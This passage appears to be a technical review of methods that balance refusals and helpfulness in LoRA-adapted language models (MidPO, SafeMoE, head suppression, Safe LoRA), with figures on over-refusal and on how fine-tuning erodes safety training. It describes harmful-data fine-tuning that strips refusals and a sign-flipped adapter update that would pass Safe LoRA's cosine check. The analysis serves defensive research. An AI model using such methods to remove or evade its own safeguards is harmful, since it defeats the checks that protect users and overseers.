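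The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is:

−log σ(c log[E(y₁)/π(y₁)] − c log[E(y₂)/π(y₂)] − m)

E(y) is the probability of answer y with the expert switched on, π(y) is its probability under the base model, c is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. MidPO's m, which ordinary DPO lacks, is the gap between the two answers' scores from a separate reward model, which rates harm for the safety expert and helpfulness for the helpfulness expert. When the gap is large, the expert has to favour the better answer more strongly before the loss becomes small.

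The experts then go into the model together. Each one adds a correction to a matrix W0 in the part of a layer that processes tokens one at a time. For a token with internal state e, the output is:

W0e + αBsAse + βBhAhe

Bs and As belong to the safety expert, and Bh and Ah to the helpfulness expert. The router computes α and β for each token, each between 0 and 1, and they don't have to add up to 1.

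Suppose the output had only two numbers, where a high first number favours a refusal and a high second number favours an answer. For the final question mark of a prompt, suppose the base model contributes (1, 2), the safety expert (3, −1) and the helpfulness expert (−1, 2).

| Weights | First number (refuse) | Second number (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, β = 0.2 | 1 + 2.7 − 0.2 = 3.5 | 2 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.5 |
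| α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 1 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 | 2 − 0.1 + 1.8 = 3.7 |
| α = β = 0.5 | 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |

A good router would use weights like those in the first row for "kill someone" and those in the second for "kill a process". But the model's state at "kill" is identical in both prompts, so the router gives that word the same α and β in each. The weights can differ only from the next word on.

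### Training only the router

In the last stage, Qi, Lyu and colleagues froze the base model and both experts and trained only the router. For each pair of answers, they checked the more helpful one with the harm model. They preferred that answer if it was safe and the other one if it wasn't. This rule has a small flaw, because the router learns to prefer an unsafe answer when both are unsafe.

The router's loss is the ordinary DPO loss on these pairs plus a penalty:

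|α| + |1 − β|

The penalty is the part of the design that most directly counters over-refusal. It is smallest when α is 0 and β is 1, so the model favors the helpfulness expert by default and uses the safety expert only where the improvement on the preference data outweighs the penalty.

The router computes each weight by multiplying e by a series of matrices and applying a sigmoid at the end. Because there is no other nonlinear step, the matrices reduce to a single weighted sum of the numbers in e, so the router has the same form as a linear probe. It can therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless ones only as well as a linear probe on the model's own states can.

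### What MidPO achieved

Qi, Lyu and colleagues compared MidPO with two other ways of training Alpaca-7B to be both safe and helpful. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. MODPO uses DPO on helpfulness with a fixed allowance for safety. A method's win rate is how often its answer beats plain Alpaca's, so 50% means no change. The table averages win rates over three test sets.

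| Method | Safety, judged by GPT-4o | Safety, by reward model | Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4o | Helpfulness, by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 57.4% | 67.6% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 74.4% | 83.9% | 54.6% | 48.1% |
| MidPO | 80.8% | 91.5% | 61.9% | 64.3% |

MidPO is ahead in every column, but the reward models used for scoring also supplied the margins for training its experts, so GPT-4o's judgments are the fairer comparison. MidPO leads Safe RLHF in helpfulness by 7 points according to GPT-4o, compared with 16 according to the reward models. In a timing test, MidPO's answers took 0.49 seconds longer than Safe RLHF's.

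None of these figures is a false refusal rate. Do-Not-Answer consists of questions a model should decline, and Qi, Lyu and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, so "helpfulness" on these two test sets mostly measures how well a model handles requests it shouldn't fulfil. Only PKU-SafeRLHF also contains safe questions. On that set, MidPO's helpfulness win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 70.0%, against 59.6% for Safe RLHF. The router also gave the safety expert more weight on the set's unsafe questions than on its safe ones. Neither result measures false refusals directly, though both are consistent with a reduction.

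The direct evidence that MidPO reduces over-refusal is a few examples. In one, a user asks how to show that they weren't to blame for a coworker's fatal accident at the office. Safe RLHF's model says that this can't be done, while MidPO's model begins with sympathy and gets a much higher helpfulness score. The claim that MidPO avoids excessive caution is plausible but unproven without results on XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark that would have been easy to add.

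### SafeMoE: adapters trained on harmful answers

For SafeMoE, Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained each adapter on harmful answers in one category, such as cybercrime or drugs and weapons. They trained the router to combine these adapters to produce safe answers, without including a safety expert.

The reasoning is that a good reply to a risky question requires knowledge of the subject. A model could flatly refuse someone who asks how to dump industrial wastewater without getting caught, or it could explain the law and suggest cheaper ways to treat the water. Replies of the second kind are hard to collect for training. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for them, about 75% of its responses were blanket refusals, so they had to keep sampling. Harmful answers cover the same subjects and are plentiful.

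They trained rank-32 adapters for Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and froze them. They then trained a router on just 800 safe and informative replies from GPT-4, in four categories. In each layer and for each token, the router scores all the adapters and uses the best two:

h = Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x

The weights w₁ and w₂ are positive and add up to 1, so the router can only choose which two harmful adapters to add and in what proportion. It can't switch them off or subtract them. Surprisingly, this still produces safe text.

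GPT-4o judged 90.8% of the answers to harmful requests safe when Mistral had 18 adapters, compared with 17.4% for plain Mistral. It also rated the informativeness of the safe answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 5.6 to 8.1 with the adapters. The gains extended to categories for which the router had no safe examples. A version built on a 3B Qwen model gave safe answers to only 62.4% of harmful requests.

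Hashemzadeh and colleagues tested over-refusal on 913 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. SafeMoE refused 1.86% and plain Mistral 1.33%. SafeMoE's rate is very low, but plain Mistral has no safety guardrails, and the comparison includes no model trained to refuse. The test also identifies refusals by openings that resemble standard ones, so it could miss a response that lectures the user instead of answering the question.

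SafeMoE's XSTest results don't directly measure over-refusal. GPT-4o judged 87% of its answers to the safe prompts "safe", but a polite refusal also counts as safe. The answers scored 6.0 for informativeness, compared with 3.8 for Mistral's, which suggests that most of them were real answers. SafeMoE's scores fell somewhat on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

Storing SafeMoE's adapters is risky because they are built to give harmful answers. Without the router, the individual adapters gave safe answers only 2.8% of the time, so they make Mistral more dangerous than it was originally. Anyone who obtains the files can load an adapter directly or merge it into the model. An ordinary refusal adapter doesn't carry this risk, since removing it only returns the base model to its original state. Hashemzadeh and colleagues have withheld the adapters' weights because of this risk, and an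 operator who built something similar would have to guard the files as closely as any other dangerous material.

### Better data for a single adapter

López-Ávila and colleagues kept a single adapter and changed its training data. They used a form of self-distillation, which means training a model on its own outputs. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful prompts, checked the refusals with a guard model, and trained the adapter to refuse without the instruction. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts produced no usable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.20%, so the adapter could also learn from the hardest cases.

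The adapter that refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts was trained on these refusals alone. To reduce these false refusals, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data and penalized any change from the base model's responses to them. They got those responses by briefly switching the adapter off, so they didn't need to load a second model.

The adapter refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when the harmless answers came from an outside data set. It refused 5.2% when Qwen wrote the harmless answers itself, using nearly the same prompts as that data set, but unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere.

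They also built pairs of related prompts, one they wanted the model to answer and one they wanted it to refuse. For instance, one prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and its partner asks for an argument that the agency's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation. Whether a model should refuse the second is a policy choice, but the pair tests whether the adapter can follow that choice without refusing the whole topic. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, without using a router, cut false refusals on 1,539 new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. That improvement was worth the smaller drop in refusals of the harmful partners, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

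The adapter did much worse outside politics. After harmless training data reduced its false refusals, it gave unsafe answers to general harmful requests nearly as often as the untrained model, partly because it had never trained on general harms. ThinkSafe, an earlier self-distillation method whose results López-Ávila and colleagues quote, did train on them. It also used a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-8B, and it rarely gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests.

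### Suppressing attention heads

Wang and colleagues don't train anything. Attention in each layer runs in several parallel units called heads, each with its own way of weighting earlier tokens, and they suspected that a few heads wrongly connect harmless nouns with refusal. Their method, semantic routing calibration, has nothing to do with routing between adapters. It works in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 30 pairs like "kill a process" and "kill someone". For each head, they measured how much attention the last token pays to the noun, and subtracted the harmful prompt's figure from the harmless one's. The heads with the largest differences form a fixed list.
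2. When a user sends a prompt, the software checks whether the first token of the response is closer to typical refusal phrases than to the prompt. If it is, the software scales down the output of the listed heads.
3. A second copy of the prompt, with strict safety instructions, runs through the unmodified model. The software subtracts part of this copy's scores when choosing the first token, to avoid an automatic refusal. For later tokens it mixes the two sets of scores, which brings the safety instructions back in.

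The tested models had already been safety-trained with rank-8 LoRA adapters, so the experiment also tests whether an operator can repair an adapter that refuses too much. The table shows the results next to those for self-distillation. The two studies used different sets of harmful requests, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Method | False refusals on XSTest | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
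|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No safety adapter | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adapter, political refusals only | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adapter, political refusals and its own harmless answers | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe adapter | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA safety training | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same, with heads suppressed | 8% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | LoRA safety training | 21% | 7% |
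| Llama 3 8B | The same, with heads suppressed | 1% | 10% |

The second and third rows are averages of two runs after 12 passes through the training data, so the second differs slightly from the 74% measured after four passes. The table omits MidPO and SafeMoE because neither has a comparable XSTest figure.

Suppressing heads removed most of the false refusals on the two larger models but added about three unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests. Many operators would accept that tradeoff. Suppressing heads accounts for only part of the improvement. On Llama 3, doing so without the second copy raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 79% to 92%, while all three steps together raised it to 99%.

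### When the router is wrong

In MidPO, the answer to a harmless request becomes evasive if the router gives the safety expert too much weight. The safety expert alone had a helpfulness win rate of only 35% against plain Alpaca on Do-Not-Answer, so relying on it too heavily could make even a model that previously had no false refusals noticeably less useful.

The opposite mistake, setting α too low on a harmful request, is more serious because the safety expert then has little effect and the high β pushes the model towards helping. A version of Alpaca trained with ordinary DPO for helpfulness alone won 33.5% of safety comparisons on WildGuardMix's harmful prompts, so its answers were usually less safe than Alpaca's own. MidPO's helpfulness expert may be milder, since it won 63% on Do-Not-Answer, though that figure comes from the reward model on a different test set.

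Softly worded requests are the most likely cause of this mistake. Karne's linear probe missed most of those that the model answered, and MidPO's router has the same simple form. The router has some advantages over a probe because it acts in many layers and is trained on the model's answers. But Qi, Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether it gives a low α to the requests that most need the safety expert.

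SafeMoE has no cautious adapter to use as a fallback. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues made the router choose one adapter based on the prompt's last token and keep it for the whole response, the answers became unsafe. When the router chose again for every token and applied the same choice across layers, 84% of the answers were safe.

Wang and colleagues' trigger can fail in both directions too. If it stays off for a harmless prompt, the user still gets a false refusal. It can also switch on for a harmful prompt, because it detects that the model is about to refuse but cannot directly detect whether the refusal is justified. In one example, a model rejected the premise of a hateful prompt about Islam, but wrote the hateful text when the heads were suppressed. Mixing in the scores from the second copy restored the rejection, so the method's safety depends heavily on that step.

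### Is it the router or the data?

Qi, Lyu and colleagues come closest to answering this question in their MidPO ablations, where they removed or replaced one part at a time. The table gives win rates against Alpaca on Do-Not-Answer, scored by the reward models.

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full MidPO | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Both experts at a fixed weight of 0.5 | 69.5% | 56.7% |
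| Router, with experts trained by ordinary DPO | 80.7% | 60.1% |
| No router or experts, ordinary DPO on the router's data | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 85.0% | 52.7% |

The router did far better than the fixed weights in the second row, but those weights were set to 0.5, which halves both experts, and another fixed pair might have done better. In the fourth row, a model simply trained on the router's preference pairs came within 4 points of full MidPO on safety and within 3 on helpfulness, and the helpfulness gap is small enough to be chance on a test of 939 questions. This model also matched Safe RLHF on safety and beat it by 15 points on helpfulness, so most of MidPO's advantage over Safe RLHF doesn't require a router.

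When the experts were trained with ordinary DPO, the routed model did worse than the one without a router. The full system's small lead seems to depend on the reward margins used to train its experts, but Qi, Lyu and colleagues didn't test a model without a router that was trained on the router's data using those margins.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran similar controls on four categories of harmful requests. Every routed version below trained its router on the same 800 safe replies.

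| Version | Judged safe | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Router, adapters trained on harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| Router, adapters trained on the same 800 safe replies | 73.1% | 7.6 |
| Router, adapters trained on 8,000 safe replies | 88.2% | 8.2 |
| Router, adapters trained on refusals | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Router, random untrained adapters | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| No router, all weights trained on 8,000 safe replies | 74.0% | 6.5 |
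| No router, all weights trained on 800 safe replies | 16.0% | 1.7 |

The third and sixth rows are the best evidence for routing in any of these studies. With 8,000 safe replies, the routed model was 14 points safer than the ordinary fine-tuned one and more informative. But the ordinary model may have been a weak baseline. In the last row, fine-tuning on 800 good replies left Mistral no safer than before and nearly useless, possibly because the training settings were badly chosen. The random adapters also give reason to doubt the safety score, because their text was mostly useless but still counted as safe 80% of the time.

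The same table weakens the case for harmful adapters. Harmful adapters beat safe ones when only 800 safe replies were available, but safe adapters trained on 8,000 replies did better still, without the storage risk. Hashemzadeh and colleagues claim only that harmful data are easier to get than harmless data on the same subjects, not that they are better.

Wang and colleagues directly tested how training data affects over-refusal. Their safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Replacing some of its general training data with OR-Bench examples, while keeping the total the same, raised this to 76%. Suppressing attention heads in the original model raised it to 87%, and doing both gave 84%. Changing the data alone thus gave about four-fifths of the improvement that suppressing heads did, although training on examples from the same collection as the test probably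 helped, and the comparison doesn't include rates of unsafe answers.

None of these four studies isolated the effect of routing, which would require training a single adapter and a routed pair on the same refusals and the same harmless look-alike prompts, then counting both kinds of error. An operator whose safety adapter refuses too much would do well to start with the training data, since look-alike prompts answered by the model itself are easy to produce and leave only one adapter to maintain.

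## Does Safe LoRA keep refusals intact after task fine-tuning?

Some task adapters make a model refuse too little. Safe LoRA corrects such an adapter after training. On Llama 2, it restored refusals almost to their original level with little loss on the task, but it worked less well on other models. When it corrects every part of an adapter, it probably just removes most of what the adapter learned.

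### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with one pass over ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table gives the harmfulness rate on 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
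| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models' refusals weakened most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes over the data did not. After five passes over Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, lower than after one, perhaps because an overtrained model also gives worse answers to harmful requests. Deliberately undoing a model's safety training takes far less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

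*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes several explanations that researchers have since proposed for why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, so that a small change to how answers begin undoes it. It may depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also drift back towards the behavior it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The damage may also depend on how similar the fine-tuning data are to the safety training data. More than one of these explanations could be true.

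Another idea is that certain harmless examples cause the damage because they push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 100 harmless examples. Selecting the examples that conflicted least with safety training gave a lower ASR than random selection, but the ASR still exceeded 52% in every condition.

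Task fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, though. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four small models on tasks with checkable answers, choosing settings by accuracy, as a developer would. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes over the data and then less common. After five passes, the two 8B models were about as safe as before, and only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average. Qwen3 4B, which initially gave harmful answers to 27% of the test prompts, mostly became safer. The two studies trained the models and measured harm differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. An operator should still measure whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe before trying to repair it.

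### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

Safe LoRA requires the weights of two models: the chat model that the operator fine-tuned, and the raw model from which its developer made it. Developers of open models often publish both. For each weight matrix that the task adapter changes, Hsu and colleagues compute the alignment matrix:

V = W_chat − W_raw

V contains everything that chat training changed in that matrix. Hsu and colleagues assume that an update in the same directions as V is compatible with safety, and that an update that deviates from them causes the damage. This assumption is rough because V also includes changes that teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

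The task adapter's update to the same matrix is ΔW = BA. Safe LoRA corrects it in four steps:

1. Build a matrix C from V.
2. Multiply the update by it, which gives CΔW.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The cosine similarity is

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries. Since CΔW = (CB)A, the correction changes only B. The adapter stays the same size, and the operator can still remove it or merge it.

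In theory, C should be a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of an update that lies in V's directions and removes the rest. To find that part for one column y of the update, look for the combination of V's columns, Vc, that comes closest to y. Setting the derivative of ‖y − Vc‖² to zero gives VᵀVc = Vᵀy, so c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀy. The closest point is Vc, and the matrix that turns y into it is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

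Hsu and colleagues call this the exact projection matrix. It took 2.17 seconds to compute, so they replaced it with a substitute that took 0.009 seconds:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The operator needs to compute the matrices only once, so speed is a weak reason for the change. But a small example shows that the substitute behaves very differently.

### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has only a 2 by 2 matrix, and write diag(a, b) for a matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Chat training changed the first direction a lot and the second a little, while the task adapter does the reverse:

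- V = diag(0.3, 0.1)
- ΔW = diag(0.02, 0.04)

Then VVᵀ = diag(0.09, 0.01) and ‖V‖ = √0.10 = 0.316, so C = diag(0.285, 0.032). The corrected update is CΔW = diag(0.0057, 0.0013), and its cosine similarity with the original is

0.000164 / (0.0447 × 0.00583) = 0.63

If τ is 0.35, the value Hsu and colleagues used for one of their tasks, the update stays unchanged. If τ is 0.7, a corrected version replaces it, and the update's size falls by 87%, from 0.0447 to 0.0058. The second entry shrinks by 97%, and the first shrinks by 72% even though it lies in the direction that chat training changed most.

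A projector leaves anything already in the right directions unchanged, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. C isn't a projector, because it shrinks the update again each time it is applied. C also depends on how far chat training moved the weights. Doubling V would double C but wouldn't change a projector.

### The exact formula changes nothing

The exact formula has a more basic problem. In the example, (VᵀV)⁻¹ = diag(11.1, 100), and multiplying everything out gives Ĉ = diag(1, 1). This is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The same happens for any invertible V, because (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹ and therefore

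Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so projecting an update onto them doesn't change it. The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is therefore always 1, and Safe LoRA never replaces an update.

The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 7B are square. If such a V is invertible, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, which would leave the fine-tuned model and its harmfulness score unchanged. If V isn't invertible, neither is VᵀV, and the formula has no result. Yet they report that the exact version lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score from 4.66 after training on harmful examples to 1.18, while the fast version lowered it to 1.055.

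The matrix they used must therefore have differed from the formula's true result. Limited numerical precision is a plausible explanation, though they don't describe how they computed the inverse. Chat training probably changed many directions very little, and VᵀV squares those small values, which makes it hard to invert accurately. In such cases, many programs use a pseudoinverse, which treats the smallest values as zero. The resulting matrix projects onto only the remaining directions. If the pseudoinverse dropped the second direction in the example, Ĉ would be diag(1, 0) and the update would become diag(0.02, 0), a reduction of 55%.

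Later work is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) measures how far each layer deviates from V with the same formula, and describes that formula as a pseudoinverse projection. *CSULoRA* (2026) builds its projectors from only the main directions of V, which avoids the problem.

### Results on Llama 2

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, giving 64 updates per adapter. They used three training sets: 100 harmful examples, 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 harmful examples, and about 50,000 Alpaca examples with nothing harmful added. They measured usefulness on the summaries with Rouge-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary. For the other two sets, they used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to general questions from 1 to 10.

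| Training data | Version | ASR | Harmfulness score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original chat model | 3.0% | 1.06 | MT-Bench 6.31, Rouge-1 34% |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 95.8% | 4.66 | MT-Bench 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 3.0% | 1.06 | MT-Bench 6.34 |
| Summaries and harmful examples | LoRA | 45.5% | 2.63 | Rouge-1 50.7% |
| Summaries and harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 1.30 | Rouge-1 49.8% |
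| Alpaca | LoRA | 86.7% | 2.25 | MT-Bench 5.06 |
| Alpaca | Safe LoRA | 6.7% | 1.09 | MT-Bench 5.62 |

The summarization result is the most useful to an operator because training had improved the model's performance on the task. Safe LoRA replaced only 7 of the 64 updates and lost less than one of the 17 Rouge-1 points that training had added. The corrected model was about as safe as one with an adapter trained on the summaries alone, which had an ASR of 9.7%. Applying Safe LoRA to that adapter reduced its ASR to 3.9% without lowering its Rouge-1 score.

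Mixing refusals into the training data worked nearly as well on this task. Hsu and colleagues used a method called SafeInstr to add ten safety examples, 10% of the number of harmful ones, and got an ASR of 10.3% and a Rouge-1 score of 50.2%. On Alpaca, SafeInstr's ASR was 80%, far worse than Safe LoRA's, but ten safety examples among 50,000 others can hardly have any effect. A fairer test might still favor Safe LoRA. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, they lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

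The figures may vary a lot between training runs. In another experiment, apparently with the same mix of summaries and harmful examples, the uncorrected adapter had an ASR of 18% rather than 45%, and Safe LoRA reduced it only to 12%. When half the data were harmful, Safe LoRA replaced 34 updates and reduced the ASR from 81% to 10%, with no loss in Rouge-1.

### Why the two harm measures disagree on Alpaca

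After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 had a keyword-based attack success rate of 87%, close to the 96% it had after training on harmful examples. But its harmfulness score from a judge model was only 2.25, compared with 4.66 after training on harmful examples.

Even without the individual ratings, the average of 2.25 shows that at most 31% of responses scored 5 and at most 63% scored 3 or more. At least 24% of all responses therefore counted as successful attacks even though GPT-4 rated them 1 (a refusal or deflection) or 2 (a warning or only general information).

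The likely reason is a change of style. The list of refusal phrases includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal", which are typical of Llama 2's long apologies. Alpaca's answers are more direct, and a model trained on them may refuse or answer vaguely without using any of those phrases. So part of the fall in ASR from 87% to 7% may be a return to Llama 2's old wording. The fall in the harmfulness score from 2.25 to 1.09 is better evidence that Safe LoRA made the answers safer.

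### Repair or erasure?

The most striking result in the table, a drop in ASR from 96% to 3%, is also the least informative, because deleting the adapter would have restored the original chat model's scores exactly. Hsu and colleagues replaced all 64 updates in this adapter, which was trained only on harmful examples. The corrected model had the same ASR as the original chat model and almost the same harmfulness and MT-Bench scores.

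Llama 3 8B is a clearer test because training on the harmful examples raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85. Full correction lowered it to 5.05. If Safe LoRA had removed only the harmful part of the update, the model should have kept some of the gain.

The formula for C suggests why. C multiplies each direction by a factor that depends on how strongly chat training changed that direction. For a square V, the average of these factors equals the root mean square of V's entries, which is roughly the size of a typical entry. In the worked example, both are 0.158. In a real model of this size, the weights are usually no more than a few hundredths, and chat training changes them by much less. If a typical change were 0.001, C would keep about 0.1% of an update in an average direction. C would keep more of an update concentrated in V's strongest directions, but the correction should nearly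 delete most updates.

If C nearly erases the update whichever V it comes from, that would also explain why Hsu and colleagues got extremely close scores for the corrected model with two versions of V. The second version replaced the raw model with a chat model that they had fine-tuned on harmful data. They conclude from the close scores that the raw model is a good stand-in for an unsafe one, but near-erasure would produce close scores even if it were not.

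Safe LoRA can still be useful despite this erasure. In the summarization experiment, the cosine test picked 7 updates to shrink and left 57 alone, which removed most of the harm while keeping the skill. The benefit may come mainly from choosing which updates to shrink, with the projection adding little. Setting the same 7 updates to zero and comparing the results would be a simple way to check, but Hsu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

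### Weaknesses of the cosine test

The cosine test doesn't distinguish an update that strengthens chat training from one that reverses it. Changing the sign of ΔW also changes the sign of CΔW, so the similarity between them stays the same. In the worked example, an update of −V would turn the chat model back into the raw model, yet its similarity is 0.96, high enough to pass almost any threshold. A low-rank adapter can't subtract all of V, but it could subtract V's strongest directions and still pass. Ordinary task training may rarely do this, but an adaptive attacker could do it on purpose.

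The test also depends on which matrices show the effects of safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Safe LoRA barely helped against a malicious adapter confined to the feed-forward parts of the model, which process each token separately.

The operator also has to choose τ or the number of updates to replace. Hsu and colleagues say the method needs no training or data, which is true of the correction itself. But they found the 11% setting by plotting harmfulness against usefulness for different thresholds, and they replaced more updates when they knew more of the data were harmful. An operator who doesn't know what is in the data would need both a safety test and a task test to make the same choice.

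### Weaker results on other models

On Llama 3 8B, training on the mixed summaries did less damage than on Llama 2, and Safe LoRA repaired less of it. The ASR rose from about 6% to 21%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 10% by replacing about 35% of the updates, with almost no loss in Rouge-1. SafeInstr was slightly safer, with an ASR of 8.5% and nearly the same Rouge-1 score. Alpaca raised Llama 3's ASR by only about 3 points at a normal learning rate, so Hsu and colleagues left it out.

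The worst result was on Gemma. Fine-tuning on the mixed data raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 93%, and Safe LoRA reduced it only to 32%, while Rouge-1 fell from 50.0% to 46.5%. The two rival methods left the ASR higher, at 50% and 91%.

Hsu and colleagues attribute the Llama 3 result to the model's weaker safety training, which would make V a poorer guide. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma, whose original harmfulness score was slightly lower than Llama 2's. Replacing more of Gemma's updates might have helped, but it would probably have reduced the model's usefulness further.

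### An independent test on newer models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, tested Safe LoRA in 2026 on two Llama and two Qwen3 models, this time with only harmless training data. They tried two ranks and two sets of matrices to adapt, and saved the adapter after each of five passes through the training data. The table compares the most accurate LoRA adapter with the most accurate Safe LoRA adapter on two tasks. The last three columns show the share of responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful.

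| Model | Task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, no adapter | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | School mathematics | 35.8% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | School mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | School mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
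| Llama 3.2 1B | Science questions | 55.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions | 74.1% | 69.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | Science questions | 75.3% | 76.8% | 27.0% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Science questions | 77.7% | 75.9% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA reduced harmful responses in six of the eight cases. In the other two, LoRA alone had made the model slightly safer than it was without an adapter, and applying Safe LoRA then reduced both accuracy and safety. Safe LoRA always lowered accuracy on the Llama models, by anywhere from under 1 point to 8 points. On Qwen3 it sometimes raised accuracy, possibly because shrinking the update undid some overfitting.

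Choosing the safest setting instead of the most accurate one can substantially reduce task accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, it lowered harmful responses from 3.2% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 67.8% to 49.7%. The model scored 45.9% with no adapter, so the safest setting kept only about a sixth of the gain from training, as one would expect if a strong correction erases the update.

Some of Safe LoRA's largest apparent gains are doubtful. When Qwen3 4B was trained on a multiple-choice science test, Llama Guard judged 49% of the most accurate LoRA adapter's responses to unsafe prompts to be unsafe, compared with 6% for the most accurate Safe LoRA adapter. But models trained on this test often answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter too, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless responses unsafe. Much of the 49% was therefore not harmful advice, although Safe LoRA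 did improve the models by making their answers more coherent.

The choice of test prompts can reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench but less safe on unsafe prompts from BeaverTails. An operator who checked only SORRY-Bench would see no need for a correction.

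## Do later correction methods lose less than Safe LoRA?

Later correction methods usually lose less than Safe LoRA, at least in their developers' own tests. In all eight comparisons below, the later method left fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA, and in six it also had a higher task score. Of the three methods compared, CSULoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA edit a finished task adapter, while GuardSpace restricts what the adapter can learn.

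### Shrinking part of an update

Safe LoRA keeps or replaces each update depending on a threshold. *CSULoRA*, from the University of Luxembourg, has no such threshold and shrinks different parts of each update by different amounts. Like Safe LoRA, it starts from the alignment matrix V, which is the chat model's weights minus the raw model's.

V has main directions on both its input side and its output side. CSULoRA keeps enough directions on each side to account for 95% of V's energy, the sum of its squared entries. Call the projector onto the kept output directions P and the one onto the kept input directions R. With P′ = I − P and R′ = I − R for everything left out, the task update ΔW splits into four blocks:

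- PΔWR, inside the kept directions on both sides
- PΔWR′, inside on the output side only
- P′ΔWR, inside on the input side only
- P′ΔWR′, outside on both sides

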